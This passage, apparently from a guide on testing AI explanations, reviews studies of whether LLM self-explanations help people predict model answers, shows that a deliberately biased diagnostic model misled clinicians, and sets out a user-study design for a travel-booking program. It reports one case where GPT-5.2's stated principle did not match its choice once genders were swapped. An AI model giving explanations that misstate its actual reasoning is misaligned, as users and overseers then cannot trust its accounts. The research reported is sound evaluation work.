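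The researchers used language models to write up to ten related questions for each explanation. Human judges decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. When an explanation implied an answer to a yes-or-no question, the models gave that answer about 80% of the time. Readers who used the explanations to predict the models' answers would therefore have been wrong about one time in five, even on these questions.

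Explanations that people found more plausible did not lead to more accurate predictions. The correlation between plausibility ratings and prediction accuracy was about 0.02. Disagreement among the raters can't account for this, because their ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38. A builder who picks the answers that users like best may therefore not make the system any easier to predict.

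The 80% figure doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because readers might have predicted many of the answers without them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added a comparison with predictions made without explanations. Participants saw a question and an answer from GPT-4, which they were told was a robot, and predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. Explanations improved people's accuracy, although some of the gain may have come from practice because the explanations came second. In a parallel test where language models made the predictions, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, which had less room to improve.

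Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a much larger test, also with language models as the predictors. Eighteen models explained their answers to questions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five models, some of them from the same eighteen, then predicted each model's answer about a similar case, in which at most two details differed. The researchers measured the share of possible improvement that explanations delivered:

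gain = (*a₁* − *a₀*) / (1 − *a₀*),

where *a₀* is the predictors' accuracy without explanations and *a₁* their accuracy with them. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%.

Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. A model's own explanations helped slightly more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. This is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models predict themselves poorly, because the advantage was small and the models were explaining an answer to a specific case, which is easier than estimating how often they would misbehave.

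However, in the models examined for this, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, and explained that it would follow a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Some prediction errors are unavoidable because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, the same model can give different outputs to the same input. If the travel program asks before rebooking in 30% of replays and buys without asking in 70%, even a perfect forecaster who must name one action will be right only 70% of the time. A builder should therefore compare people's predictions with the results of repeated runs.

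Smoother wording may not help. In a second paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used software to find which parts of a text had most influenced a model's answer. They put these parts into explanations using either a fixed template ("The model mainly relies on the following sentences") or a smoother version written by a language model. GPT-5 mini then predicted the first model's answer to another question about the same text. The template with whole sentences raised its accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points, while the smoother version raised it by about 2.

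Step-by-step reasoning that the model wrote before answering helped even more, raising accuracy by 18 to 24 points. Much of this gain seems to have come from information about the text rather than about the model, because reasoning by Llama-3 raised accuracy by 24 points for its own answers and by 18 points for other models' answers.

Most of these tests measure how well one language model predicts another. People may read less carefully than a model or lose interest, so a builder who screens explanations with such a test should still try the best ones on people.

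### When an explanation makes a wrong answer convincing

An explanation can also make people more willing to accept bad advice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model that was sometimes wrong. People relied more on the model's answers when they came with explanations, whether the answers were correct or not.

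People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained contradictions. The travel program could therefore put a link to the seller's refund terms next to its answer. The builder should also not let a language model hide contradictions between, say, the ticket search and the conflict calculation, since a contradiction could alert the traveller to a mistake.

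Experts are vulnerable too. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions. In some cases the clinicians also saw a model's prediction, with or without an image showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced it. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased.

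| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The images could have exposed the bias, because they showed the model relying on irrelevant parts of the X-ray. But they recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the images may have given some protection, but not enough to undo the harm.

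If the standard model had made all the predictions in this study, the explanations would have looked harmless and perhaps slightly useful. A test of the travel program must therefore include cases where the program is wrong.

### A test the builder can run

1. *Collect decisions with a known best choice.* Tell each participant what matters on the trip, such as "Missing this meeting would cost you €3,000." With the train and flight from the example, this makes the flight the better choice, because the threshold is €1,000.
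2. *Include wrong recommendations*, such as the train in this case. In some of these, make the program's answers wrong as well, for example by giving the train's risk as 3%. Use real mistakes from the program's log where possible.
3. *Assign people at random to three groups.* The first sees only the recommendation and the list of tickets. The second also sees a fixed summary of risks and refund terms. The third sees the summary and can ask questions. Comparing the last two groups shows what the questions add.
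4. *Have everyone accept or refuse each recommendation.* To test prediction too, ask what the program would do in a few new situations, and check the predictions against replays.
5. *Score right and wrong recommendations separately.*

The number of participants depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose people without answers predict the program's behaviour correctly 50% of the time, and the builder wants to detect a rise to 65%. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, the number of judgements needed in each group is roughly

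*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 166.

A slightly more exact formula gives 170. Detecting a rise to only 60% would take about 390.

These judgements have to be independent, but ten judgements by the same person aren't, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person makes *k* judgements and the correlation between them is *r*, the builder needs 1 + (*k* − 1)*r* times as many judgements. With ten judgements each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each group needs 323 judgements, which takes 33 people instead of 17.

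The same calculation applies to wrong recommendations. To detect a rise from 50% to 65% in how often people refuse them, each group needs 170 independent judgements of wrong recommendations. If one recommendation in five is wrong, each group must make 850 judgements in total, compared with 340 if half are wrong. The smaller test costs less, but participants who keep seeing mistakes may become more suspicious than real travellers would be.

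Suppose the builder gets these invented results for the first and third groups. The last two rows assume that one recommendation in five is wrong, that accepting a wrong one costs €90, and that refusing a right one costs €10 in wasted time.

| | Recommendation only | With summary and questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right recommendations | 70% | 90% |
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 40% | 60% |
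| Correct decisions overall | 68% | 80% |
| Average loss per decision | €9.60 | €11.60 |

The overall score rises by 12 points, but people are no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. They accept 20 percentage points more of both. Because wrong tickets cost more than needless refusals, the average loss goes up. If half of the recommendations were wrong, the share of correct decisions would be 65% in both groups.

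The builder should then look at which wrong recommendations people accepted. If the program understated the train's risk, the forecast needs fixing. If it correctly gave the risk as 8% and people still chose the train, they may not have known how to use the figure. In that case, the builder could add the €1,000 threshold to the summary and run the test again with new participants.
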